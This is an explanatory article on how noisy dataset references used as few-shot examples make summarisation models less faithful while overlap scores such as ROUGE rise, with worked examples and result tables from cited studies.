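# Noisy reference texts in few-shot prompts: why overlap scores rise while faithfulness falls

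## What is a noisy reference, and how does it end up in a prompt?

People often give a language model a few-shot prompt, which contains a few worked examples of a task, such as news articles with their summaries, followed by a new article to summarize. The examples usually come from a published dataset. In many of these datasets, the summaries contain facts that are missing from the articles, and researchers call such summaries noisy references. A model that has seen a few of them tends to put unsupported facts into its own summary, and its score for resembling the dataset's summaries can rise at the same time.

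Research on this effect deals mainly with news and medical summaries, and to a lesser extent with sentences that describe a table of data.

### Sources, references and prompts

The source is the text or data that the model has to summarise or describe. The reference is the answer that the dataset stores with that source. A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. In zero-shot prompting it holds an instruction and the new source, and nothing else. In few-shot prompting a handful of source and reference pairs come first, and each pair is a prompt example. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, tested ten models with prompts of this form:

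```
Article: [source 1]. Summarize the article in one sentence. Summary: [reference 1]
   ... examples 2 to 5 in the same form ...
Article: [new source]. Summarize the article in one sentence. Summary:
```

The prompt's last line stops where the answer should begin, and the model writes the answer. The examples don't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so they affect only its response to that prompt. Fine-tuning has a more lasting effect because engineers train the model further on the examples, which changes its weights.

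A base model has learned only to continue text, so it needs examples more than an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training in following instructions. When Zhang and colleagues gave the base version of GPT-3 an article about a £140,000 handbag and an instruction to summarise it, the model wrote a summary and then continued with a question about the article's main idea. On one news dataset, adding five examples to the prompt raised annotators' coherence ratings for the largest base GPT-3 from 2.65 to 3.95 on a five-point scale.

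Researchers commonly use the references in the same dataset in three ways. They fine-tune models on them, which makes each successive word of a reference more probable given the source. They include some in prompts as examples, usually taken from the part of the dataset set aside for training. They also score a model's output by comparing it with the reference for the same source. A peculiarity in how the references were created can therefore affect what a model learns, what its prompt contains and how its output is scored.

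### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true of the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative primary for mayor of London. The reference says the election is in 2016, but the article doesn't give the year. It says that Boris Johnson, the mayor at the time, would step down "next year", so a reader could work out the date only by knowing when the article appeared. The reference is therefore factual but unfaithful to its source. Conversely, a summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in an article is not factual.

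The year 2016 is an unsupported fact, meaning a statement that a reader cannot infer from the source. Paraphrases and ordinary inferences do not count as unsupported. A contradiction is a statement that the source rules out. One model in the study, a fine-tuned version of an early GPT, produced a sentence about the same article that contained both faults. The sentence gave the year as 2016, which was correct but unsupported. It named the candidate Zac Goldwin, but no Conservative MP of that name exists. It also said he was seeking to become Labour's candidate, although the article presents Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival.

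Maynez and colleagues distinguish extrinsic hallucination, which adds material from outside the source, from intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents material in the source. Intrinsic hallucination includes more than outright contradiction. For example, if an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President but doesn't connect them, a summary that refers to "President Obama" contains an intrinsic hallucination.

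Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept one that improves the summary, and point out that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, told their human judges to count any addition against a sentence, even a true and valuable one. The stricter rule is more practical because a judge needs only the source to apply it. Telling a correct addition from an invented one requires information beyond the source.

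### How overlap scores work

Human judging is slow. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, cited an estimate that even a simple manual evaluation for one summarisation conference would take more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE, the family of measures that Lin introduced, replaces the judge with a count of the words that an output shares with a reference. The unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. In both cases:

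- Recall: R = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference
- Precision: P = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the output
- F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

A word that occurs twice in the output and once in the reference gives one match.

ROUGE-L takes word order into account without requiring the words to be neighbours. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Call its length L. For a reference of m words and an output of n words:

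- Recall: R = L ÷ m
- Precision: P = L ÷ n
- F1 as above

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The output "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" has the same words as the first output, but only two of them match the reference in order, so it scores 0.5.

Lin's original ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measured recall. Recall over the full text favours long outputs because they have more chances to match, and a fixed length limit makes results hard to compare between datasets. Nallapati and colleagues (2016) gave these reasons for reporting F1 in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*. Padding lowers precision, which lowers F1. BLEU, an older measure from machine translation, relies on precision.

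These formulas do not include the source article, so a word that occurs in both the output and the reference counts as a match whether or not the article supports it. Dhingra and colleagues observe that such measures rest on the assumption that the reference is the ideal text for a system to produce.

### How an accurate sentence becomes a noisy reference

That assumption is doubtful for most large datasets, because their references were written for other purposes. Training a summariser takes many pairs, which researchers collect by finding web texts that already look like a document and its summary. Zhang and colleagues call the result "incidental" supervision.

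XSum is the clearest case. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 archived BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Each opens with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author and labeled in the page's code. The researchers used this sentence as the reference and the rest of the article as the source. Sources average 431 words and references 23. The researchers wanted a task that a program could not solve by copying sentences, and they succeeded: 36% of the words in XSum's references do not occur in the source, compared with 17% in two older datasets from CNN and the Daily Mail. Many of these new words only paraphrase the source.

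A journalist writes the opening sentence as part of the article, so later sentences can assume the reader has read it. One XSum article is about a light aircraft that killed two people on a beach in Portugal. Without its opening sentence, the text begins by saying where "the incident" happened, before the reader knows what the incident was. The Goldsmith article likewise starts with an unnamed MP who feels honoured. If a year, a first name or a place appeared only in the opening sentence, the remaining text doesn't support that fact. The original BBC article didn't have this problem. The researchers introduced the noise when they paired the opening sentence with the rest of the article.

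CNN/DailyMail began as a reading test. Other researchers took articles from the two news sites and turned the bullet-point highlights published with each one into fill-in-the-blank questions. Nallapati and colleagues put the highlights back in their original order and treated them as a summary of three or four sentences. The training set alone has 286,817 article-summary pairs. Here the article stays whole, which probably explains part of the dataset's lower noise. However, the highlights do not always read as a connected paragraph.

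Hospital records show the same mismatch for other reasons. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used notes from a Boston hospital, with the instructions doctors write for departing patients as references and the section called Brief Hospital Course as the source. A doctor may tell the patient something that nobody recorded, something recorded in another part of the file, or something that changed just before discharge. Hegselmann and colleagues state that such additions are common and usually not errors. They also released the same references with a longer source containing all the preceding notes. With that source, a fact from elsewhere in the notes becomes supported, even though the doctor's text is unchanged.

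*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), a thesis on a related dataset, adds two more sources of noise. Researchers may fail to extract every note, and some information exists only in structured tables. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, treat noise as ordinary in naturally occurring references and use hospital discharge summaries as their test case.

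In WikiBio, a dataset for describing tables, the source is a table of facts about a person and the reference is a description of that person from Wikipedia. The table for the musician Michael Dahlquist lists his birth, death and occupation as a drummer. The reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which no reader could infer from the table. Dhingra and colleagues found extra information in 62% of WikiBio's references. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pairs advertisements for houses in Melbourne with structured data about each house, and these advertisements also contain selling points missing from the data.

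### The audit of XSum

Maynez and colleagues made the best-known measurement of the problem in 2020. They randomly sampled 500 articles from the XSum test set. For each article, they collected the reference and the outputs of four models trained on XSum, for a total of 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article, marked the spans that the article did not support, and labeled each span as extrinsic or intrinsic. A summary counted as having unsupported content only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words.

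By that fairly strict rule, 76.9% of the references contained unsupported or misrepresented content. Extrinsic material appeared in 73.1% and intrinsic material in 7.4%. The overall rates for the models' summaries were similar, at 73.1% to 79.3%, but 16.9% to 19.9% of these summaries misrepresented the article (an intrinsic fault), a higher share than in the journalists' references.

Other counts for XSum are similar. In *XL-Sum*, Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) introduced a newer collection of BBC articles in 44 languages. They had two annotators compare about 250 pairs from each dataset, including XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Their rule was looser, since they counted a problem if either annotator objected. Zhang and colleagues' annotators rated XSum's references at 0.37 for faithfulness and CNN/DailyMail's at 0.84, on a scale where 1 means every rating was "faithful".

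| Dataset | Source | Reference | References with unsupported content | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC article without its opening sentence | The opening sentence | 76.9% (includes misrepresented content) | Maynez and colleagues |
| XSum | As above | As above | 71.7% | Hasan and colleagues |
| WikiBio | Table of facts about a person | Description from Wikipedia | 62% | Dhingra and colleagues |
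| XL-Sum (English) | BBC article without its bold summary | The bold summary | 37.4% | Hasan and colleagues |
| CNN/DailyMail | News article | Bullet-point highlights | 24.6% | Hasan and colleagues |

These percentages don't measure how serious each addition is. In XL-Sum, more than three quarters of the references with extra information added only details such as a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym. One had "President-elect Joe Biden" where the article lacked the "Joe". Hasan and colleagues found almost no references that conflicted with their articles, and none in XSum. XSum and XL-Sum both come from BBC pages, so the BBC's style cannot fully explain the gap between them. The rule for extracting the summary may also matter.

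Maynez and colleagues then checked whether the models' additions were true. Annotators reviewed 1,869 model summaries that contained unsupported or misrepresented material, and could consult Wikipedia and Google as well as the article. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. A summary passed only if all three annotators accepted everything in it, so one with the right year but a wrong surname failed. The share of individual facts that were false must therefore have been lower. The researchers did not check the references this way, but presumed them true because journalists had written them.

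If that presumption is right, the journalist adds a year because he or she knows it. A model that has learned to write in the same manner also produces a sentence with a place for a year, but the article doesn't supply one, so the model fills in whatever its earlier training makes most likely. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, gives an example of the same situation, in which a table lists a person's profession as writer and the reference begins by calling the person French. Nothing in the table points to that nationality over any other, so a model that imitates the reference can only guess.

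A model with more general knowledge makes better guesses, though a correct guess is still unfaithful. Among the four models in the 2020 audit, the one first trained on a large body of general text made true additions three times as often as the one that copied words from the article (6.6% of all summaries against 2.2%). These models were small by present standards, so the 90% figure doesn't estimate how often a current model's additions are false.

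### When the references are worse than the model

In the 2020 audit, the references and the models' summaries were about equally unfaithful, as one might expect of models trained on such references. Later work on XL-Sum found the references clearly less consistent with the article than the models' summaries. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries Generated by Large (and Small) Language Models*, measured consistency by fact-checking and by question answering, and the references scored lower on both.

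The judge in that study was a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and it might have scored text similar to its own too highly, but human ratings show the same pattern. In *mFACE* (2022), a study of XL-Sum across many languages, people rated how far each summary could be traced to its article. References averaged 0.31, while the six variants of the system under test averaged between 0.44 and 0.52. The same people rated the references highest for general quality, at 0.88 against 0.84 to 0.86 for the variants. A noisy reference can be well written, which makes it easy to overlook when choosing examples for a prompt.

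Limited space is another reason noisy pairs get picked. Zhang and colleagues chose articles of 50 to 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) so that five would fit within the limited amount of text their tested models could take in. But when Gilhuly and Shahzad spot-checked XL-Sum articles of under 100 words, they very frequently found facts in the summary that the article lacked, so they dropped all articles that short from their test. A short source has less to support a summary, so choosing short examples to save space may fill a prompt with the noisier pairs of an already noisy dataset. With five XSum examples in the prompt, the faithfulness of the best instruction-tuned model in Zhang and colleagues' study fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

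## How much less faithful does a model become after seeing noisy references?

The fall from 0.97 to 0.77 comes from a human evaluation of ten language models by Zhang and colleagues. Annotators rated summaries from XSum and CNN/DailyMail on the same scales. One dataset has very noisy references and the other fairly clean ones, so comparing them gives some indication of whether the noise caused the fall.

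### How the evaluation worked

The researchers drew 100 articles from each dataset's validation set, which developers use for checks rather than training. Each model summarised CNN/DailyMail articles in three sentences and XSum articles in one, to match the references. In the five-shot condition, the prompt also contained five articles with their reference summaries from the same dataset's training set. The researchers picked the XSum examples by hand because random draws sometimes included articles that earlier processing had made unreadable.

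Six of the ten models were base models and four were instruction-tuned. Because the researchers had limited computing power and access, they tested only six OpenAI models zero-shot: three sizes of base GPT-3, and the instruction-tuned Instruct Ada, Instruct Curie and Instruct Davinci. The other four, including Meta's OPT and an early Anthropic model, wrote only five-shot summaries. For comparison, the researchers included the reference summaries and the output of Pegasus and BRIO, two models fine-tuned for summarisation.

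Three annotators, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated each summary. They answered yes or no to whether it was faithful, and scored it from 1 to 5 for coherence (whether it reads as a connected whole) and relevance (whether it picks out what matters in the article). A faithfulness score of 0.77 means that 77% of the answers were yes.

### Faithfulness on XSum

Five models have XSum ratings in both conditions, and all five scored lower with examples in the prompt. XSum's own references scored 0.37. Comparing each fall with the gap between the model's zero-shot score and the references shows how far the examples moved the model towards them:

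Share of the distance = (zero-shot − five-shot) ÷ (zero-shot − 0.37)

| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Change | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci (175B) | 0.97 | 0.77 | −0.20 | 33% |
| Instruct Curie (6.7B) | 0.96 | 0.85 | −0.11 | 19% |
| Instruct Ada (350M) | 0.81 | 0.63 | −0.18 | 41% |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 0.80 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 26% |
| GPT-3 (6.7B) | 0.77 | 0.75 | −0.02 | 5% |

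The figures in brackets show each model's number of parameters, or weights, in billions (B) or millions (M). The researchers inferred the sizes of the instruction-tuned models from their names. The smallest base GPT-3 is missing because it kept returning empty text.

After five examples, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness score fell by 0.20, a third of the initial 0.60 gap between the model and the references. Its share of "unfaithful" answers rose from 3% to 23%. The size of the drop doesn't follow model size, since the middle-sized instruction-tuned model's faithfulness fell least.

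With only 100 articles, chance could account for some of these differences. If each article counts as a single yes or no, the standard error of Instruct Davinci's change is about 0.05, and the fall is more than four times that. The falls for Instruct Ada and Instruct Curie are a little under three times their standard errors. GPT-3 175B's fall is less than twice its standard error, and the 6.7B model's change of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a loss of faithfulness on XSum is therefore much stronger for instruction-tuned models than for base models.

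Pegasus and BRIO scored 0.57 and 0.58 on XSum, about two thirds of the way from Instruct Davinci's zero-shot score to the references. Five examples in a prompt had half as much apparent effect, which is striking because XSum's training set holds 204,045 pairs, according to Maynez and colleagues. But Pegasus and BRIO are different models, and nobody in this study rated them before they were trained on XSum, so their scores can't show how much more a single model would change if it saw more noisy references.

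*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) found a related weakness by testing whether models give a higher score to a factually consistent summary than to an inconsistent one. T0 and FLAN-T5, two model families whose training included XSum, did worse on XSum articles than models tested zero-shot. The study suggests XSum's inconsistent references as a possible cause, but T0 and FLAN-T5 differ from the other models in many other ways.

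### CNN/DailyMail as a comparison

Five examples of any kind might conceivably make a model less faithful, perhaps by distracting it from the new article. The CNN/DailyMail results make that unlikely. References there scored 0.84, and the instruction-tuned models hardly changed:

| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci (175B) | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Instruct Curie (6.7B) | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
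| Instruct Ada (350M) | 0.88 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 0.76 | 0.99 | +0.23 |
| GPT-3 (6.7B) | 0.29 | 0.97 | +0.68 |
| GPT-3 (350M) | 0.29 | 0.86 | +0.57 |

The difficulty of XSum articles alone doesn't explain the lower faithfulness on XSum, because without examples Instruct Davinci scored almost the same on the two datasets (0.99 and 0.97). With examples, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.21. The four models tested only with examples also scored lower on XSum (0.63 to 0.74) than on CNN/DailyMail (0.94 to 0.99). If the examples were typical of their datasets, about three of the five XSum references were unfaithful to their articles, compared with about one of the five from CNN/DailyMail.

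The base models behaved differently. GPT-3 175B was poor at the task without examples. Its zero-shot summary of the article about the £140,000 handbag called the bag the most expensive in the world, which contradicts the article. Five examples raised its faithfulness from 0.76 to 0.99, well above the 0.84 of the human-written highlights used as references. If the model had merely reproduced the fault rate of its examples, it would have ended near 0.84. The examples seem instead to have taught it what a summary is.

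A base model can therefore learn both the task and the faults from the same examples. On XSum, learning the task would raise faithfulness while the noise lowered it, so GPT-3 175B's net loss of 0.11 may understate the harm from the noise. Instruct Davinci could already summarise and had almost no room to become more faithful, so its loss is probably a cleaner measure of that harm.

The share-of-the-distance calculation is informative only when a model starts well above the references in faithfulness, which isn't the case on CNN/DailyMail. Instruct Ada started only 0.04 above them and fell by 0.04, so its share would be 100%, and GPT-3 175B started below them.

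### What improved at the same time

While Instruct Davinci's faithfulness on XSum was falling, its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83, the highest coherence score in the whole evaluation. The ratings for the other models are more mixed:

| Model, on XSum | Coherence, zero-shot → five-shot | Relevance, zero-shot → five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci | 4.41 → 4.83 | 4.28 → 4.33 |
| Instruct Curie | 4.27 → 4.28 | 4.34 → 3.80 |
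| Instruct Ada | 3.90 → 3.54 | 3.87 → 3.07 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 2.78 → 4.69 | 3.52 → 4.03 |
| GPT-3 (6.7B) | 3.16 → 4.19 | 3.39 → 3.36 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that using current references as few-shot examples makes instruction-tuned models write worse summaries. The summaries got worse on all three measures for Instruct Ada, on faithfulness and relevance for Instruct Curie, and only on faithfulness for Instruct Davinci. A user who read Instruct Davinci's summaries without opening the articles would probably have preferred the five-shot versions.

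XSum's references scored only 4.13 for coherence, lower than Instruct Davinci's summaries with no examples, so the model can't have learned a higher standard of coherence from them. It may instead have learned their form, which is to state the news directly. Its zero-shot summary of the handbag article began "The article discusses". Pegasus and BRIO, which had learned the same form through fine-tuning, also scored high on coherence (4.73 and 4.68).

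Fine-tuning on doctors' notes also produces better prose and worse faithfulness. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on clinicians' discharge instructions, with the hospital-course section as the source. For each summary, two clinicians who didn't know which system had written it marked the errors and settled their disagreements. They also scored its quality from 1 to 5.

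| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction only | Fine-tuned on clinicians' references |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, total | 29 | 57 |
| Unsupported facts | 21 | 50 |
| Contradictions of the source | 8 | 7 |
| Consistency with the source | 4.08 | 3.03 |
| Coherence | 3.83 | 4.43 |
| Fluency | 4.05 | 4.53 |

Unsupported facts account for the whole increase. Unsupported procedures went from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8, while contradictions stayed about level. This is what we would expect if the references were responsible, since such instructions often add true facts. A general loss of accuracy should have produced more contradictions too. The experiment changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show how much effect a few prompt examples would have.

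The yes-or-no ratings for XSum don't allow the same check, because they count additions and misreadings together. Separating them would be useful because XSum's references contain far more additions than misreadings, while strong models mostly misread the source. In *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucination across many tasks, 83% of the hallucinations that researchers examined in summaries by the more capable models misrepresented the source, and 17% added something from outside it. If Instruct Davinci's extra faults were mainly additions, the case against the references would be considerably stronger.

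### Weak points of the comparison

The XSum result comes from a single set of five example pairs. The standard errors above account for the choice of test articles but not the choice of examples, so another five pairs might have produced a fall of 0.10 or 0.30. The references' score of 0.37 comes from the validation set, and the five references in the prompt could have scored higher or lower. Picking the examples by hand removed unreadable articles, which if anything should have made them cleaner.

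The example articles were also very short, and short articles tend to have noisier references, so the prompt may have contained more noise than XSum as a whole. In that case, the measured fall in faithfulness is fair for this prompt but overstates the fall to expect from a prompt with longer articles.

A more serious difficulty is that XSum and CNN/DailyMail differ in style as well as noise. XSum's references reword the article more than CNN/DailyMail's highlights do, and a model that rewords and condenses more has more chances to make mistakes, even if every example it has seen is faithful. Length can't explain the fall, because the zero-shot prompt for XSum also asked for one sentence and Instruct Davinci still scored 0.97. Rewording might explain part of it, although freelance writers hired by the researchers reworded much more than Instruct Davinci did and still scored 0.93. But a model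 may make more mistakes than a careful writer when it rewords.

Finally, the models tested date from 2022 and are several generations behind those in use now. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice between zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning as an open question while the references are this poor. Their ratings support the specific claim that five XSum examples made three instruction-tuned models clearly less faithful, while five CNN/DailyMail examples did not. Estimates of the effect in current models have to come from newer work.

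### Later comparisons

The closest later test is by Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*. They compared zero-shot with two-shot prompts on 100 items from each of eight datasets, including CNN/DailyMail but not XSum. For this comparison, they measured faithfulness with two automatic metrics rather than human ratings. SummaC estimates whether the source implies each sentence of the summary, and AlignScore is a model trained to judge whether the information in two texts agrees.

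With a plain instruction and two examples, GPT-4.1's average ROUGE score rose from 19.2 to 21.6 and its AlignScore fell from 72.2 to 57.6. GPT-5's scores changed less, with ROUGE rising from 17.0 to 18.4 and AlignScore falling from 72.9 to 70.0. OpenAI's o1 and o3 also scored higher on ROUGE and lower on AlignScore, although o1's AlignScore fell by only 0.4. Taken at face value, the results extend the pattern to much newer models and suggest that some of them are less affected by it.

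These figures may be unreliable for several reasons. GPT-4.1's SummaC score rose slightly, from 34.1 to 35.3, while its AlignScore fell, so it isn't clear that the model became less faithful. Some changes on single datasets are implausibly large. GPT-4.1's AlignScore dropped from 87 to 19 on one collection of news stories and rose from 41 to 89 on a collection of how-to guides. For one of the other prompting methods, the zero-shot and two-shot faithfulness scores are identical on all eight datasets, which looks like a copying error. AlignScore also seems unstable in this setting. When Yuan and Zhang varied only how long Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before answering, its AlignScore on CNN/DailyMail varied between 49 and 62.

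Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* that the automatic measure SummaC can give faithful XSum summaries low scores. It looks for a single article sentence that implies each summary sentence, but a good one-sentence summary draws on several. They used a different detector for XSum, and it found no hallucination in about 85% of the five-shot summaries by the 13-billion-parameter base models they had trained. That is higher than the score annotators gave any base model in the 2023 evaluation, but the detector and the annotators may not have caught the same faults. The experiment had no zero-shot condition for XSum, so it can't show whether the examples made the summaries less faithful.

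At least one study found the opposite effect. In *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023), few-shot prompting substantially reduced hallucinations when models summarised documents as evidence for checking a claim. Annotators sorted the summaries into four grades, from faithful to completely wrong, and rated 89% as either faithful or having only minor errors. This agrees with GPT-3's results on CNN/DailyMail. Examples don't inherently reduce faithfulness, and they can improve it a good deal when a model needs to be shown the task.

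Other researchers still tune few-shot prompts without measuring faithfulness. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025), a study of dialogue summarisation, compared prompts with 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 examples for GPT-4o, using ROUGE and BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to the reference. Neither metric uses the source, so neither could have revealed a loss of faithfulness like Instruct Davinci's.

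## Why does the overlap score go up when faithfulness goes down?

Prompt examples show a model how the references in their dataset are written, and an output in the same style shares more words with those references. Much of the resulting gain in overlap is unrelated to unsupported facts.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset built like XSum contains this pair:

- Source: "Police said a cyclist was hurt in a collision with a van on Mill Road on Monday. She was taken to hospital."
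- Reference: "A 34-year-old woman has been seriously injured in a crash in Cambridge."

The source doesn't give the woman's age or the city, and it doesn't say that her injuries were serious. The reference is therefore noisy, even if all three additions are true. It has 12 words if "34-year-old" counts as one. Here are three possible outputs, scored by ROUGE-1:

| Output | Words | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
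|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "A cyclist was taken to hospital after a collision with a van on Mill Road" | 15 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| News-style: "A woman has been injured in a crash on Mill Road" | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Invented: "A 27-year-old woman has been seriously injured in a crash in Norwich" | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The plain output is faithful but shares only the word "a" (twice) with the reference. The news-style output is also faithful, since "she" supports "woman", and it matches eight words. The invented output has the wrong age and city but gets the highest score.

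The news-style output already achieves about four fifths of the gain from the plain output to the invented one, because it covers the same content as the reference (the injury, not the hospital) and words it the same way. Length matters little here, since a 12-word output with two matches would still score only 0.17. It matters more when the lengths differ a lot. If a model writes 50 words and the reference has 23, F1 cannot exceed 2 × 23 ÷ 73, or 0.63.

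The invented output's two extra matches are "seriously" and a second "in". Neither "27-year-old" nor "Norwich" matches anything, and deleting the false age would raise the score to 0.87. The false city scores better than the false age because "in Norwich" shares the word "in" with "in Cambridge".

A simple rule says when a guess pays. Let M be the number of matches and N the total number of words in the output and the reference together:

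- Current score: F1 = 2M ÷ N
- Expected score after adding one word that has probability p of matching: 2(M + p) ÷ (N + 1)
- The second is higher when p is greater than M ÷ N, which is half the current score

When a summary scores 0.87, adding another word raises the expected score only if the word has more than a 43% chance of matching. At 0.30, a 15% chance is enough. Low-scoring summaries can therefore gain from guesses that are unlikely to match, especially inside stock phrases whose other words are likely to match. Even adding the age, "27-year-old", raises the score from 0.80 to 0.86 if the scoring program splits it at the hyphens, because "year" and "old" then match.

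Copying the style tends to bring invented details, because a model that has learned to open with "A 34-year-old woman has been" may add an age that the source doesn't give. But it can omit the age and lose little overlap. "A woman has been injured in a crash" scores 0.80 with no unsupported word, although it also drops the location. On ROUGE-2, the three outputs in the table score 0, 0.48 and 0.73, so the news-style output keeps about two thirds of the gain. The trade-off between overlap and faithfulness is partly avoidable on either measure.

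### Scores of models that have learned the references

Models that have learned one dataset's style score well on that dataset and badly on others. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, ran two fine-tuned models on 50 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail:

| Model | ROUGE-1 on XSum | ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus, fine-tuned on XSum | 0.48 | 0.20 |
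| BART, fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 0.20 | 0.39 |

General summarising skill can't explain why the order reverses. BART takes about 97% of its words from the article on both datasets. On XSum, this makes it like the plain output above, and it scores about as low.

Katwe and colleagues attribute part of Pegasus's low score on CNN/DailyMail to hallucination. This is uncertain because their measure counts words that don't appear in the article, which can be either paraphrases or inventions. New words in the reference summaries are ambiguous in the same way. *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) compares datasets' own summaries with newly written ones and finds that the originals often contain more new wording but are somewhat less factually correct, which it calls "fake high-abstraction".

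A larger comparison comes from Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. They used text-davinci-002, which appears to be the model listed as Instruct Davinci in the human evaluation described earlier. It saw only an instruction to summarise the article in a set number of sentences. For comparison they ran T0, whose training included CNN/DailyMail and XSum but not Newsroom, another news dataset. Each ROUGE-1 score below, on a scale of 0 to 100, covers 500 test articles:

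| Dataset | Used to train T0? | T0 | text-davinci-002, zero-shot | T0's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Yes | 44.2 | 28.8 | 15.4 |
| DailyMail | Yes | 43.0 | 38.7 | 4.3 |
| CNN | Yes | 35.1 | 31.9 | 3.2 |
| Newsroom | No | 25.6 | 27.4 | −1.8 |

T0 leads only on the datasets whose references it was trained on. Its lead is largest on XSum, where the references differ most from the wording of their articles. BRIO, which was fine-tuned only on XSum, scores even higher there, at 49.7.

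Readers preferred the model with the lowest scores. Goyal and colleagues showed people 100 BBC articles from 2022 with a one-sentence summary from each of the three models. By majority vote, text-davinci-002's summary was best or tied for best on 57% of articles, against 30% for T0 and 20% for BRIO. BRIO's summary was the worst on 56%, often because readers found misleading or incorrect information in it.

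The test was somewhat unfair to BRIO. It had been trained on articles without their opening sentence but was now given whole articles, which spoiled about 30% of its summaries. The researchers replaced those summaries by hand where they could. Otherwise they removed the opening sentence and ran the model again, which often produced factual errors. Even so, a lead of 21 ROUGE-1 points on XSum was no guide to which model readers would prefer, although earlier work had treated a difference of about five points as a reliable sign of human preference.

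### One model with and without examples

These comparisons involve different models. A cleaner test would run one model on the same XSum articles with the same instruction, once with examples and once without. Goyal and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on XSum without examples, and it scored 28.78 for ROUGE-1, 7.64 for ROUGE-2 and 20.60 for ROUGE-L. Comparing these scores with a five-shot score from a different study would be less reliable, because a different instruction or different test articles can also change the score. Zhang and colleagues ran Instruct Davinci both ways, but they plot their systems' ROUGE-L scores without giving a number for each model.

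The nearest substitutes each differ in an important way. The 2.4-point rise in GPT-4.1's ROUGE that Yuan and Zhang reported is an average over eight datasets that don't include XSum. *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (2023) uses XSum, but compares two amounts of exposure to the dataset's references. With a single example in its prompt, Google's PaLM-62B scored 18 ROUGE-2 points lower than the same model fine-tuned on XSum's whole training set.

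In another experiment, a small model trained for the task rewrote summaries from an unchanged PaLM-62B. This added 6 points of ROUGE-2 and 8 of ROUGE-L, and the rewritten summaries outscored those from few-shot prompting of a PaLM model almost nine times as large. Training on the references apparently raises an XSum score more than a large increase in model size does. These scores can't show how much of the gain came from style and how much from unsupported facts.

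The direct evidence that a few XSum examples raise a model's XSum score is therefore weaker than the evidence that they lower its faithfulness. A rise is very likely, since fine-tuned models learn from the same references and score far higher, but its size for a five-example prompt is harder to estimate.

### How overlap and faithfulness correlate

Zhang and colleagues compared automatic scores with their annotators' ratings across whole systems, counting a model with examples and the same model without them as two systems. They used Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether the automatic score and the human rating put them in the same order:

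- τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. The first four metrics in this table compare an output with the reference, and the last two compare it with the source:

| Metric | XSum, faithfulness | XSum, coherence | CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
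| ROUGE-L | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| METEOR | −0.22 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | −0.23 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| BLEURT | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| SummaC | 0.26 | −0.41 | 0.54 |
| QAFactEval | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

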